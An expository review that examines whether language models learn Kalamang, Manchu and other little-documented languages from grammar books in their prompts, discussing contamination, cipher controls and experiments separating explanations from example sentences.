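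A model can guess some features of Kalamang's grammar without learning them from the grammar book. There are six ways to order subject, object and verb, so Kalamang's basic order carries at most 2.6 bits of information. It carries less than that because Kalamang uses subject, object, verb, the most common order in the world's languages. Grammatical features also tend to go together. A language that puts the verb last usually puts words like "in" and "on" after the noun, so one correct guess makes the next easier. A correct answer about such features therefore doesn't show whether the model learned them from the book or relied on what it knows about languages in general.

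The counting argument proves even less about how the model translates. Aycock and colleagues' word-for-word substitution uses the same word list, and therefore the same tens of thousands of bits, but nobody would say that a program that swaps words has learned Kalamang. A language model does much more with the list, but it already looks up words, puts them in order and smooths the result for other languages. Counting bits can show that facts passed from the prompt into the translation, but not that the model gained a new way of handling facts.

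### Controls for a sound experiment

The surest way to guard against recall is to create new material. After the model's training has ended, an experimenter can randomly reassign the meanings in a word list and check whether the model follows the new list, which can't have appeared in any earlier text. Enciphering a language does the same for whole texts. Testing the model without any reference material is also necessary, but failure on that test wouldn't rule out recall, because the model may have learned things in training that a bare request doesn't bring out. Adding a little real Kalamang that doesn't help with the test sentences would show how much a cue alone improves the results.

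A test of grammar has to change a single rule and keep the vocabulary the same. For example, two versions of the book could differ only in whether *=at* marks the object or the subject. The same sentence would then mean "the dog eats the fish" in one version and "the fish eats the dog" in the other, but a model relying on common sense would choose the first translation both times. The examples in the book would have to change along with the rule, or the model could copy the old pattern from them. To test whether the explanation alone is enough, the experimenter would leave out every example that shows the rule.

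Luck needs more attention than it usually gets, because the answers depend on so few bits of information. Twenty correct sentences are weak evidence if they all depend on one rule. If that rule has two equally plausible versions, a model that guesses one and sticks to it will get all twenty right half the time. If the sentences instead test twenty independent rules, each with two such versions, the chance of guessing them all is about one in a million.

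Acquisition is the hardest to demonstrate because the experimenter has to know what the model could do beforehand. Xie's and Garg's teams knew this because they had generated all the training data. Outsiders can test whether a commercial model fails at an operation in familiar languages, but a failure may only mean that they prompted it the wrong way. *In-Context Learning for Robots* proposes tests that define novelty relative to a controlled training history. For language, that would mean removing every instance of some operation from the training text, training a model on the rest, and then teaching it the operation from a page in the prompt. This would be extremely expensive for a model the size of the leading ones.

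## Did the models already know the language?

Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't check whether a model trained on Visser's grammar. If it did, the test is contaminated, meaning the training data included material the test assumes is new. In *True Zero-shot MT*, Ruder (2024) describes Kalamang as essentially absent from pretraining text, but also expects that most models have processed some text in most languages found on the web. Both can be true, because a model could have processed the whole grammar and retained almost nothing. The grammar has about 100,000 words, which is one part in a hundred million of a ten-trillion-word training set.

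### How Kalamang could have reached the training data

Kalamang material was online before any of the tested models existed. Visser's doctoral thesis, an earlier version of the grammar, came with an open archive of recordings and an online dictionary. *Of mace and monkeys* (Visser, 2021) added five texts with glosses and translations, and *Kalamang IDS wordlist* (2021) added a word list to a database that compares vocabulary across languages. The book followed in January 2022 as a free download, with its typesetting files on GitHub, a code-sharing site that many developers use for training data. Aycock and colleagues count about 3,300 Kalamang sentences with English translations in all.

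Researchers working on the translation test made more copies of the grammar book. According to Eyuboglu and colleagues, Tanzer's team converted the book's typesetting files into plain text, and Aycock's team later released its own version with the examples and explanations separated. Asawa and colleagues printed no sample questions from the test, to avoid leaking more of it.

Models also get some help from the many words that Kalamang has borrowed from Malay. For example, New Guinea World, an online reference on the region's languages, traces *pingan* ("plate") to Malay *pinggan*. One of Visser's texts, about a man who tricks his friends by swapping old tobacco for new, opens with the Malay words for "now" and "event" and gives every year in Malay. A model that knows Indonesian can understand those parts without having learned any Kalamang. This can raise a model's score even without the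 grammar book, but it isn't contamination, since an Indonesian reader would have the same advantage.

### Translation without the book

Several studies have checked how well models translate Kalamang zero-shot:

| Direction | Model | Score | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into Kalamang | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 11.0 | chrF++ | Aycock and colleagues, 2024 |
| Into Kalamang | Six models | 6.0 to 20.2 | chrF | *MiniMax-01*, January 2025 |
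| Into Kalamang | GPT-4.1 | 16.1 | chrF++ | Shaw and colleagues, 2025 |
| Into English | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 12.7 | chrF++ | Aycock and colleagues, 2024 |
| Into English | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.3 | chrF++ | Ravikumar and colleagues, July 2026 |
| Into English | GPT-4.1 | 11.3 | chrF++ | Ravikumar and colleagues, July 2026 |
| Into English | GPT-5.2 | 12.0 | chrF++ | Ravikumar and colleagues, July 2026 |

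A score of 12 is very low. The sentence "my sister lives in town" gets about 7 chrF++ against the reference "the dog ate the fish" because they share some letters. Longer sentences usually share more, including whole words such as "the". Ravikumar and colleagues also tried NLLB, a translation model from Meta that covers 200 languages, and had it treat Kalamang as Indonesian. It scored 9.2, so loanwords alone don't help a translator much. The same three language models scored between 20 and 23 on Tuatschin, a Swiss dialect of Romansh with some text online in related varieties.

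The 2026 check is the most informative because its 500 test sentences come from the grammar itself. GPT-5.2 appeared years after the book, so it could have memorised the translations and recited them. Its score of 12.0 rules that out, at least for a plain request. GPT-5.2 probably doesn't know Kalamang vocabulary well either, since word-for-word substitution scored 18.2 into English in Aycock's study, though on different sentences.

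The evidence is a little less clear for translation into Kalamang. The highest score without the book in the *MiniMax-01* report, 20.2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is about what word-for-word substitution scores in that direction. Claude may have known some Kalamang words, or it may have filled its answers with Malay ones. But its score rose to 55.7 with the book, and knowledge it could already use without the book can't explain that gain.

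### Knowledge that only a prompt brings out

A low zero-shot score doesn't rule out recall, because the model may have knowledge that a bare request doesn't bring out. For example, it might have memorised the book's English translations without linking them firmly to the Kalamang sentences.

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, studied this kind of memory in Bloomz, a model with seven billion weights whose developers had fine-tuned it on the FLORES translation test. They used BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 based on the runs of one to four words it shares with a reference translation. On FLORES, Bloomz scored between 40 and 90 when translating into eight languages, including English and Tamil. On two other collections of sentences, its translations from English into Tamil and two more Indian languages scored near zero. On FLORES, it scored above 10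 into a few languages even when translating from Ewe and Māori, neither of which it had trained on. Bloomz had memorised the target sentences and needed only a hint of which one to produce.

Changing the source sentence often failed to stop this. When another model reworded the sources by translating them from Portuguese, Bloomz still scored above 60 when translating from five languages into Tamil. Names seem to be one of the hints, since replacing every name in a sentence lowered Bloomz's score by 10 to 20 points. But the comparison model, Llama 3.1 8B, also lost about 10 points. The references still contained the old names, so much of the drop may have nothing to do with memory.

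Llama, the comparison model, may also have trained on the test data. Tan and colleagues treat it as uncontaminated because nobody has reported that it trained on FLORES. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) compiles earlier contamination checks and marks FLORES as contaminated in all seven models for which it has a result, including Llama 3.1 8B. Llama could have trained on FLORES and memorised little of it, which would fit its ordinary scores. In any case, a developer's silence about Kalamang is weak evidence that a model never trained on it.

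If a model had memorised Visser's English translations, a few glossed words might be enough for it to reproduce the right one. However, Bloomz reproduced its memorised sentences in response to plain requests, and the models in the table do not do this with Kalamang.

Aycock and colleagues also came close to testing a cue by itself. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash a long description of the grammatical features of Kalamang and English, with no Kalamang text. The model scored 10.8 translating into Kalamang and 13.9 into English, about the same as with no material. Across their other prompts, scores rose with the share of the test's words that the prompt contained. If the book merely cued a stored skill, translations of words missing from the prompt should also have improved. But the description was a weak cue, and a page of real Kalamang might do more.

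A small amount of prior knowledge could still help alongside the book. Models seem to use what they know even when a task supplies everything they need. *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025) describes a puzzle in which solvers work out the Georgian alphabet from place names. Reading the letters one by one gives *Sakartvelo*, the Georgian name for Georgia, and GPT-4o gave that answer. OpenAI's o1 wrote "Georgia", which nobody could get from the letters alone. An experimenter has to make such knowledge unusable to measure how much it contributes.

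### The Manchu experiment

In *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages*, Pei, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with Manchu, a critically endangered language of northeast China. Manchu was an official language of the Qing dynasty (1644–1911), so scholars have produced many dictionaries, grammars and translated texts. Models are therefore more likely to know some Manchu than Kalamang. The test had 337 sentences to translate into English, 70 from a book of dialogues and 267 from a seventeenth-century soldier's diary.

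Pei's team built a separate prompt for each sentence. A program first split the words into stems and suffixes. Where a word had two possible analyses, such as *tere* ("that") or *te-re* ("sitting"), the prompt gave both for the model to choose between. The program then looked up each stem and suffix in a dictionary, along with set phrases that contained them. Next, it added the ten most similar sentences from a collection of 3,520 pairs, whose English side was machine-translated from Chinese. The researchers had also matched 26 grammatical features to passages from two grammars, and the program finally added the passages for the features it found in the sentence.

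They added one kind of material at a time and kept the best version of each before moving on. The results below are for GPT-4o. SBERT uses a neural network to compare the meanings of two sentences, and its scale here also runs to 100.

| Material in the prompt | BLEU | chrF | SBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 21.9 | 34.2 |
| Words split into parts | 3.1 | 21.7 | 33.5 |
| Dictionary added | 7.6 | 32.7 | 61.1 |
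| Similar sentences added | 8.8 | 33.7 | 61.4 |
| Grammar excerpts added | 8.9 | 33.8 | 60.4 |
| Instructions to analyse the sentence first | 8.5 | 33.4 | 59.0 |

The dictionary helped by far the most, and entries for the stems alone brought BLEU to 7.4. Adding ten randomly chosen sentences to the full dictionary barely helped, so the similarity of the examples mattered. Grammar excerpts made no clear difference, and asking the model to analyse the sentence before translating lowered all three scores.

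Pei and colleagues conclude that grammars hardly help, but their dictionary already contained a good deal of grammar. In one example, GPT-4o was given only the stems and wrote "the ruler of the banner comes". With an entry explaining the suffix *-ha*, it correctly changed "comes" to "came". With an entry for the set phrase, it then correctly changed "ruler" to "lieutenant-general". The model already had explanations of the main suffixes before it was given the grammar excerpts, so the excerpts had less to add.

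Larger models made better use of the material. With the dictionary and similar sentences but no grammar excerpts, Llama 3 scored 0.3 BLEU with one billion weights, 1.8 with three billion, 3.1 with eight billion and 6.3 with 70 billion. GPT-4o scored 8.8 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, scored 12.4. The smallest Llama often failed to give a translation, so its score is weak evidence of how well it learns. Even the best BLEU scores are low, partly because the measure, like chrF, penalises wording that differs from the reference translation.

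The team also used the method to create training data. DeepSeek-V3 translated 42,240 Manchu sentences, and the researchers used the results to train a small translation model with about 300 million weights. The model did extremely badly when trained on only the 3,520 original pairs. When the team added the machine-translated pairs, it matched the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.

### Changing the letters

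To check whether the models already knew Manchu, Pei and colleagues disguised it with a cipher. The cipher replaces each vowel with the next one in the series a, e, i, o, u, and each consonant with the next one in the alphabet, wrapping around at the end, so *amban* becomes *encep*. They applied the cipher to the test sentences, the dictionary and the Manchu half of the example sentences, and left the English alone. A model could still look up *encep* in the prompt, but anything it had memorised about *amban* would no longer match.

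When the Manchu was disguised with a cipher, scores fell slightly for most models and noticeably more for DeepSeek-V3. Pei's team suggests that DeepSeek-V3 had processed more Manchu because it trained on large collections of Chinese text. Larger models might also have memorised more Manchu, but the cipher should have made that memory much less useful, and in the Llama family the larger models still kept their advantage. Most of the improvement from the dictionary and examples therefore seems to come from the prompt.

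The word *morisa* means "horses", but the dictionary entry in the prompt gave only *morin*, "horse", and did not explain the plural suffix. In the original spelling, the model still translated it as "horses". When the word was disguised with the cipher, the model wrote "horse". When the prompt used the original spelling and included an entry for the suffix, it wrote "horses" again. The model seems to have used prior knowledge along with the supplied material. But a single pair of answers could also differ by chance, because the models' settings allowed some randomness.

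### How far the cipher can be trusted

A model that knows some Manchu could work out the cipher. The cipher shifts vowels and consonants each by a fixed amount, so there are only 5 × 21 = 105 possible settings, and one familiar word is enough to find the right one. For example, *mini*, "my", becomes *nopo*, which the dictionary in the prompt still defines as "my". A model that connects the two words could see that *m* became *n* and *i* became *o*, and work out every other letter from there. Shuffling the vowels among themselves and the consonants among themselves would allow 5! × 21! settings, or about 6 × 10²¹, but a model that recognized enough words could work out that code too.

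If a model decodes the enciphered text, it can still use the Manchu it remembers and its score stays high, so a small drop would underestimate what it already knew. Fang's team showed with disguised reviews that models can exploit a consistent code, but decoding a whole sentence of a barely known language is much harder than classifying a review, and the models in the cipher test were not told to reason first. The models of late 2026 can reason at length before answering, so they would be more likely to decode the text. Marmonier and colleagues have since used stronger ciphers.

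A cipher also leaves the grammar intact. Disguised Manchu still puts the verb last and adds suffixes with one meaning each, as Turkish and Mongolian do, so a model can apply what it learned from those languages. The test can distinguish words the model remembers from words the prompt supplies, but it can't show that the model learned a new kind of grammar. Pei and colleagues left the grammar excerpts out of the disguised prompts because the excerpts mix Manchu and English words, which makes it difficult to change only the Manchu. They also caution that the results may not apply to languages whose word parts are harder to separate.

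Another gap is that the soldier's diary has a published English translation, which the cipher does not hide. The Bloomz experiments suggest that a model that had memorised the translation might recover a sentence from a few dictionary definitions. This is unlikely to have happened on a large scale, because the BLEU scores were 12 or less, and Bloomz scored several times higher on its memorised sentences.

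Other side effects can make a cipher exaggerate what a model knew. Changing the letters changes how a model splits words into tokens, and unfamiliar spellings may split into more tokens that are harder to match with the dictionary. The cipher also scrambles the names of people and places. A model that copies a scrambled name into its English translation loses points, whether or not it knows any Manchu. Researchers could measure these effects by applying the same cipher to an invented language, where any drop in score must come from the new spelling. Without that comparison, the small drops for most models are hard to interpret. DeepSeek-V3's larger drop is better evidence of prior knowledge, because side effects should lower every model's score by a roughly similar amount.

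The most direct way to check whether the models already knew Kalamang would be to test them with an enciphered version of Visser's grammar. This should be feasible because the book prints Kalamang words in italics within its explanations and its typesetting files are public, so a program could find most of the words to change. Another way to avoid contamination is to use a book that was never online, such as the Kanuri grammar that Shaw's team scanned. The models translate Kalamang poorly without the book, which suggests that a cipher would reduce their performance only slightly, apart from the side effects of the new spelling.

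## Do models learn from the grammar's explanations or from its example sentences?

Visser's book explains the grammar in prose and gives translated example sentences. A model could be learning from the explanations, somewhat as a linguistics student would, or using the examples to look up words and copy patterns, as it does in any language. Aycock and colleagues doubted that the explanations mattered, because linguistic knowledge has rarely improved language software. They tested the explanations and the examples separately and concluded that almost all of the improvement in translation comes from the examples.

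### The book cut in two

The researchers sorted the book's text by its formatting and by hand. The translated examples, with their glosses and some word pairs, came to about 18,000 tokens, and the explanations to about 81,000. Gemini 1.5 Flash then translated the 100 test sentences in each direction. Aycock and colleagues report these chrF++ scores:

| Material in the prompt | Tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
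|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations | 81,000 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples | 18,000 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 100,000 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The example sentences make up less than a fifth of the book, but on their own they gave about 85% of the whole book's gain in translation into Kalamang and all of its gain in translation into English. Llama 3.1 8B, whose context was too short for the whole book, also translated better with the examples than with the explanations. It scored 9.7 against 3.3 into Kalamang, and 22.1 against 14.3 into English.

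According to the paper's introduction, adding explanations to examples changes the chrF score by +0.7 points for translation into Kalamang and −0.3 into English, but these figures come from different comparisons. For Kalamang, the researchers compared the whole book with a tidied list of its glossed examples, which scored 33.7. For English, they compared it with the examples as they appear in the book. Using the examples as they appear for both directions gives +3.6 and −0.3, while using the tidied list gives +0.7 and +1.6. The explanations add little by any of these figures, but 3.6 points may not be negligible, since Aycock and colleagues cite a finding that people reliably notice a difference of about three points.

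### Does vocabulary account for the scores?

The explanations alone doubled Gemini's score in both directions, which seems odd if models can't learn from them. Aycock and colleagues attribute the gain to vocabulary. An explanation of a Kalamang ending quotes Kalamang words and translates them, so a model could learn the words without learning the rule.

Aycock and colleagues measured each prompt's coverage, the share of the distinct words in the correct translations that also occur in the prompt. They then fitted a straight line relating coverage to score across 17 prompts and methods. Coverage accounted for 84% of the variation in scores for translation into Kalamang and 87% for translation into English. They conclude that the explanations give no significant advantage beyond the words they contain.

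The published figures put the line for translation into Kalamang at

chrF++ ≈ 14.4 + 0.37 × coverage,

with coverage in per cent. For translation into English, the line is 13.5 + 0.31 × coverage. The table compares the scores these lines predict with the actual ones.

| Direction | Material | Coverage | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into Kalamang | Explanations | 35.0% | 27.3 | 22.6 |
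| Into Kalamang | Examples | 41.4% | 29.6 | 30.8 |
| Into Kalamang | Whole book | 45.7% | 31.2 | 34.4 |
| Into English | Explanations | 66.3% | 34.0 | 27.5 |
| Into English | Examples | 69.4% | 35.0 | 34.7 |
| Into English | Whole book | 77.0% | 37.3 | 34.4 |

Coverage more than accounts for the doubled score, but it explains little of the gap between examples and explanations, which have nearly the same coverage. The lines predict a gap of about two points for translation into Kalamang and one into English, but the actual gaps are eight and seven. The examples therefore help in some way beyond the words they contain. They show how words are used, and a model can copy whole sentence patterns from them.

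The lines also fit the scores too loosely to rule out a small benefit from explanations. Scores for translation into Kalamang are typically about four points off the line, more than the 3.6-point difference in dispute. A prompt with all the book's sentence pairs, without glosses, scored 26.6, while one with only a few pairs chosen for each test sentence scored 38.9, though both had 46.3% coverage. Much of the good fit comes from three settings with a recorded coverage of zero. Without them, coverage accounts for only 57% of the variation in scores into Kalamang.

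The measure makes even less sense for translation into English. It counts English words, which Gemini already knows, and a model can't learn which Kalamang word means "boat" just from seeing "boat" somewhere in the prompt. The explanations cover 66% of the English words largely because Visser wrote them in English. The count is also inconsistent, because the researchers recorded zero coverage for one of the 17 settings, a 68,000-token summary of grammatical features that was nearly all in English. Counting the Kalamang words that are translated in the prompt would be a better measure for both directions.

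Aycock and colleagues also checked whether longer prompts scored higher and found no significant relationship. But the check used only three prompts (the whole book and its two parts), and three points can hardly show a significant relationship unless they lie almost exactly on a line.

A better control would keep the words of the explanations but corrupt the rules, for example by shuffling the sentences or stating each rule wrongly, without changing coverage. If the score stayed at 22.6, vocabulary alone would explain it. Aycock's team didn't run such a control. They did compare outputs for seven test sentences, but that is too few to settle the question. With a few retrieved examples, Gemini tended to get the words right but the meaning of the sentence wrong. With explanations alone, it sometimes got the general meaning but lacked the words.

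### What the cut does to the text

The book's explanations rely partly on its examples, so the experiment cannot fully separate the two. In a passage that Aycock and colleagues reproduce, Visser explains that *lenget*, "villager", comes from *leng*, "village", and becomes *lenget=at* when it is the last word of an object phrase. She then refers the reader to a numbered example. The prompt with only the explanations omits that example, so the model gets the rule and two vocabulary items but no sentence that shows the rule in use. A human reader would also learn poorly from a textbook with every worked example removed, so the low score for explanations alone may partly result from the gaps left in the text.

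The examples contain grammar too, because their glosses label endings such as *=at*. When the researchers removed the glosses from the tidied list, Gemini's score for translating into Kalamang fell from 33.7 to 26.6, although coverage rose from 39.3% to 46.3%. Its score for translating into English hardly changed. Glosses also translate individual words, so the seven-point drop is probably partly due to lost vocabulary. But a gloss is a linguist's analysis of a sentence, and the experiment counts everything the model gained from it as learning from examples.

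Adding explanations to a prompt that already contains examples also can't show whether a model understands the explanations. A thousand glossed sentences illustrate most of the common rules repeatedly. Someone who has worked out from them that *=at* marks the object gains nothing from a paragraph that says so, even if they understand it. The scores fit this account. In translation into Kalamang, explanations added 11.6 points when the prompt was otherwise empty and 3.6 when it already contained the examples. In translation into English, the changes were 14.8 and −0.3. The experiment shows that this book's explanations are nearly redundant once a model has its examples, but it doesn't show that models can't learn from explanations. The finding matters for deciding what to collect for a little-documented language, and Aycock and colleagues recommend collecting translated sentences.

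### Nepali, Guarani and a small translation model

The researchers repeated the test with Nepali and Guarani, which Gemini already knew to some extent. They used a grammar of each and 1,012 FLORES sentences. For Nepali, no part of the book moved the score by as much as one point. For Guarani, the book did harm:

| Material in the prompt | Into Guarani | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 41.3 |
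| Explanations | 19.3 | 34.5 |
| Examples | 25.8 | 41.8 |
| Whole book | 22.2 | 38.7 |

These results are better evidence against explanations than the Kalamang ones because the test is ten times larger. The explanations lowered Gemini's score by about seven points, which wouldn't have happened if the model had merely ignored them. Perhaps the 57,000 tokens of linguistic prose distracted it from a task it could already do fairly well. If long prose does this, the Kalamang scores reflect the benefit of the explanations minus the harm from distraction, and the benefit itself could be larger than 3.6 points. A model that handles long prompts better might benefit more.

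Aycock and colleagues also asked whether the task needs a large language model. They fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-weight version of NLLB, Meta's translation model, on about 1,200 sentence pairs from the Kalamang book, with no explanations, glosses or word list. The training took an hour on one graphics processor. NLLB scored 34.2 into Kalamang, against 34.4 for Gemini with the whole book, but its 28.6 into English was nearly six points below Gemini. When the researchers added the 400 sentence pairs that come with the translation test, NLLB rose to 38.7 into Kalamang and 36.9 into English.

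A score of 34 into Kalamang is therefore not evidence that a model has understood Visser's explanations, because NLLB can match it without receiving them. But NLLB reached that score by updating its weights over many passes through the sentences, while Gemini used the material in its prompt with no change to its weights. When the prompt contained only the same sentence pairs, Gemini scored 26.6 into Kalamang and 33.1 into English.

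### Tasks about the grammar itself

Translation may be the wrong test for a reference grammar, because linguists write these books to describe a language, not to teach it. Aycock and colleagues therefore gave Gemini two tasks that depend more directly on grammar. They also tried another kind of grammatical information, a summary from Grambank, a database that records language features in a standard form. An entry might state that Kalamang has no definite article and English has one, and explain what a definite article is.

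In one task, Gemini had to pick the original Kalamang sentence over a version with two neighbouring words swapped, two random words swapped, or all the words shuffled. Guessing would get half of these right, and Gemini got 99 to 100% right in English. In Kalamang, the examples did as well as the whole book or up to five points better. They beat the explanations alone by up to 18 points on the shuffled sentences. The best prompt combined the examples with the Grambank summary, which added up to three points, or about three of the 100 test sentences. None of the researchers speaks Kalamang, so they couldn't check that every altered sentence was wrong. Kalamang speakers can move an object to the front, so some of the altered sentences may have been acceptable.

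In the other task, Gemini wrote glosses for 97 Kalamang sentences, given each sentence split into parts and its English translation. The table shows the share of parts that Gemini labelled correctly, and a score from 0 to 100 for the grammatical labels alone. The last row shows the results of a simple program that labels each part based on frequency.

| Method | All labels correct | Grammatical labels |
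|---|---|---|
| Gemini, examples and Grambank summary | 46.1% | 50.5 |
| Gemini, examples | 45.4% | 49.0 |
| Gemini, whole book | 40.1% | 43.4 |
| Gemini, explanations | 21.0% | 15.6 |
| Frequency program | 44.0% | 57.8 |

Aycock and colleagues conclude that models can use grammatical information when the task calls for it and the information comes in a suitable form. The evidence for this is weak. Adding the Grambank summary to the examples improved results by less than one point, and the frequency program did better than every Gemini prompt on the grammatical labels. Shaw and colleagues later cited the paper as evidence that the grammar was useful for producing glosses, but adding the book's explanations to the examples lowered accuracy by five points.

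This failure is stronger evidence against the explanations than the translation scores are. Visser's prose explains the labels that Gemini had to supply, yet the model did worse with it. This may be partly because the long prompt distracted the model here too, although the Grambank summary is nearly as long as the explanations and did no harm.

### Sixteen languages

In *Back to School*, Hus and Anastasopoulos (2024) tested grammar books on a wider range of languages with GPT-4-turbo, which has a context of 128,000 tokens. Their 16 languages included Kalamang, Guarani, Wolof, and Natugu from the Solomon Islands. They compared four prompts: the translation request alone, the request with dictionary entries, the request with dictionary entries and example sentences, and all of these plus a grammar of 40,000 to 120,000 tokens. For each word of a test sentence, a program chose the two closest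 dictionary entries and two sentences containing similar words. Six languages had dictionaries too small to use, so their prompts left out the dictionary entries.

When GPT-4-turbo translated out of English, the prompt with the grammar was best for three languages. Words and sentences without the grammar were best for twelve, and for Guarani no material at all was best. Into English, the grammar was best for six languages, words and sentences for four, and no material for six. These are the cases where the grammar came out ahead, in chrF++:

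| Direction | Language | No material | Words and sentences | With grammar | Clear lead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From English | Gitksan | 7.8 | 13.3 | 15.9 | Yes |
| From English | Natugu | 6.8 | 12.0 | 17.0 | Yes |
| From English | Wolof | 23.2 | 25.6 | 26.0 | No |
| Into English | Chuvash | 25.4 | 24.2 | 26.8 | Yes |
| Into English | Gitksan | 14.0 | 24.4 | 24.6 | No |
| Into English | Kalamang | 11.3 | 27.6 | 34.8 | Yes |
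| Into English | Kimbundu | 19.3 | 24.3 | 25.0 | Yes |
| Into English | Latgalian | 49.8 | 48.5 | 50.3 | No |
| Into English | Natugu | 13.2 | 9.9 | 23.7 | Yes |

The last column shows whether the lead over every other prompt was statistically significant. Only Kalamang and Natugu gained more than three points from the grammar. In translation from English, however, adding the grammar to a prompt that already had the words and sentences lowered the score for 13 of the 16 languages. Kimbundu fell from 26.2 to 14.4, Dogri from 34.3 to 24.9 and Kalamang from 41.9 to 37.3.

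The effect of adding the grammar depends on the direction of translation, which is hidden when only the best prompts are counted. When GPT-4-turbo translated into English, adding the grammar to the words and sentences raised its score for 11 languages, but for five of those it scored even higher with no material. The directions may differ because most of the example sentences came from the same collection as the test. They are close examples to follow when writing in the language, and adding a book-length grammar may have made GPT-4-turbo follow them less. In Aycock's experiment, however, the explanations helped slightly into Kalamang and not at all into English, which is the opposite pattern. The studies used different models and prompts, and nobody has explained the conflict.

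Hus and Anastasopoulos suggest that grammars help most where a language has under 1,000 translated sentences in public collections. Among the four languages with none, translation into English was best with the grammar for Gitksan, Kalamang and Natugu, but not for Dogri. Chuvash, Kimbundu and Latgalian each have over 100,000 such sentences and still gained a little. The quality of the text probably matters too. Most of the grammars were scans, with tables run together and stray page numbers, and scores were lower for books whose text a small language model predicted less well. The Kimbundu grammar was in French and the Chokwe grammar in Portuguese.

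These results show that a whole grammar is often a poor use of prompt space. Ravikumar and colleagues say the results also corroborate Aycock's finding that models learn mainly from the examples, but Hus and Anastasopoulos never separated a grammar's explanations from its examples. When GPT-4-turbo's translation from Kalamang into English improved by seven points, the model had received hundreds of additional translated sentences along with the explanations, and either could have produced the gain.

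### Later models

Gemini 1.5 Flash's failure to use explanations may not carry over to stronger models, since it was the cheaper of two Google models in 2024. Nobody appears to have repeated Aycock's split of the Kalamang book with a leading 2026 model. The closest result is from the GPT-4.1 rerun, where adding the book to the sentence pairs helped little. In the Manchu experiment, too, grammar excerpts made no clear difference once GPT-4o had a dictionary and similar sentences.

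Tests with invented languages suggest that the answer depends heavily on which model is tested. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, gave models formal rules, including word pairs, but no example sentences. With the smallest grammar, GPT-5 translated 97% of sentences exactly, while the much smaller GPT-5-nano translated under 5%. An experiment on GPT-5-nano alone would have suggested that models can't use written rules at all. In *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation* (2025), grammar excerpts worked better than example sentences for translation into English, though the advantage shrank as the sentences became more complex.

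The amount of text and the task also matter. In *Making Large Language Models Speak Tulu*, Devadiga and Chopra (2026) had models answer questions in Tulu, a language of southern India, using a prompt of about 2,800 tokens. Removing the grammar rules lowered grammatical accuracy by 25 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 24 for GPT-4o and 8 for Llama 3.1 70B. Removing the 10 to 15 examples lowered it by only two or three points. This is the reverse of the Kalamang result, but the conditions favoured the rules. Devadiga and Chopra had written the rules for this purpose, in 1,200 tokens, and an automatic checker scored the answers against the same rules.

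The most informative work from 2026 comes from Pei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Grammar*. They tested translation into English from Xibe, a close relative of Manchu, and Chintang, a language of Nepal. The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families, the largest with 31 billion weights, and the prompts asked them to reason step by step. Every prompt had dictionary entries and no example sentences. Some prompts added only the short grammar rules that applied to the sentence, so the model didn't have to search a book for them. Others placed the same rules in a guided analysis, which went through the sentence phrase by phrase and left blanks for the translations. These are the chrF scores for three of the six models:

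| Model | Language | Dictionary | With rules | With guided analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Xibe | 34.6 | 35.9 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Chintang | 28.8 | 31.6 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | Xibe | 28.3 | 29.0 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | Chintang | 25.3 | 26.5 | 34.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Xibe | 27.4 | 16.1 | 22.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Chintang | 23.1 | 17.9 | 29.8 |

A plain list of rules raised the largest model's score by one to three points and lowered the small Gemma 4 E4B's by up to 11. Across all six models and both languages, the list raised the score in half of the 12 cases. Models therefore gained little from the rules alone, even when they didn't have to search for them. The guided analysis helped much more, especially for Chintang. It also identified the subject, the object and how the phrases fitted together, although Pei and colleagues describe it as the same information in a better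 order. Their program took these details from linguists' annotations of each sentence, while a model with only the rules had to work them out.

*Syntax as a Rosetta Stone* (Purushothama, Thronson and colleagues, 2026) found something similar for Coptic, the last form of the Egyptian language. An analysis of the sentence helped less than a dictionary did, but the two together worked better than the dictionary alone, across models of different sizes.

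Grammatical information can therefore improve a translation when someone has already applied it to the sentence, but these models seem to have trouble applying it themselves. Pei's team also trained four of the smaller models to write the analyses. They soon reproduced the format, but they often misidentified how words were related or chose the wrong sense of a word, and their translations remained much worse than those made with the supplied analysis.

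## Can a model apply a grammar rule that it has only read?

The experiments with Visser's grammar can't answer this question, because a model may have trained on the book and can copy from its thousand examples. Aycock and colleagues removed the examples, but this left gaps in the explanations. In *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025) kept the explanations whole and tested the examples alone for comparison. They also made their own languages, so no model could have trained on them.

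### Languages made with a cipher

The researchers adapted Wikipedia's pages on French and Latin grammar, then used a program to encipher every French or Latin word in the prompt and leave the English unchanged. The result is a language with regular grammar, a description in plain English and known correct answers. Knowing French doesn't help a model with this language unless the model breaks the cipher.

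Simple ciphers are too easy to break. Earlier studies found that some models can read text in which each letter has one fixed substitute, as in the disguised Manchu, and shuffling the letters is probably no safer. Modern encryption would stop models from reading the text, but it would also destroy the grammar, because changing one letter of the original changes the encrypted text throughout. The encrypted forms of *jeu* ("game") and *jeux* ("games") would have nothing in common, so there would be no plural ending to learn.

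Marmonier and colleagues therefore replaced some letters with a single letter and others with a consonant-vowel pair. A reader can't tell whether a seven-letter word stands for seven original letters or four, but a given French ending always becomes the same new ending. Each of the 1,400 test cases has its own random key and is, in effect, its own language. For half of the French cases, the program also reversed the order of the letters in the sentence, which turned plural endings into prefixes and put articles after their nouns. The researchers rewrote the grammar to match.

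### One plural, step by step

Suppose the model has to translate "the confessions". The French is *les aveux*, from the singular *aveu*. One of the keys includes these substitutions:

| French letter | a | e | l | s | u | v | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | du | mé | n | v | p | sé | ri |
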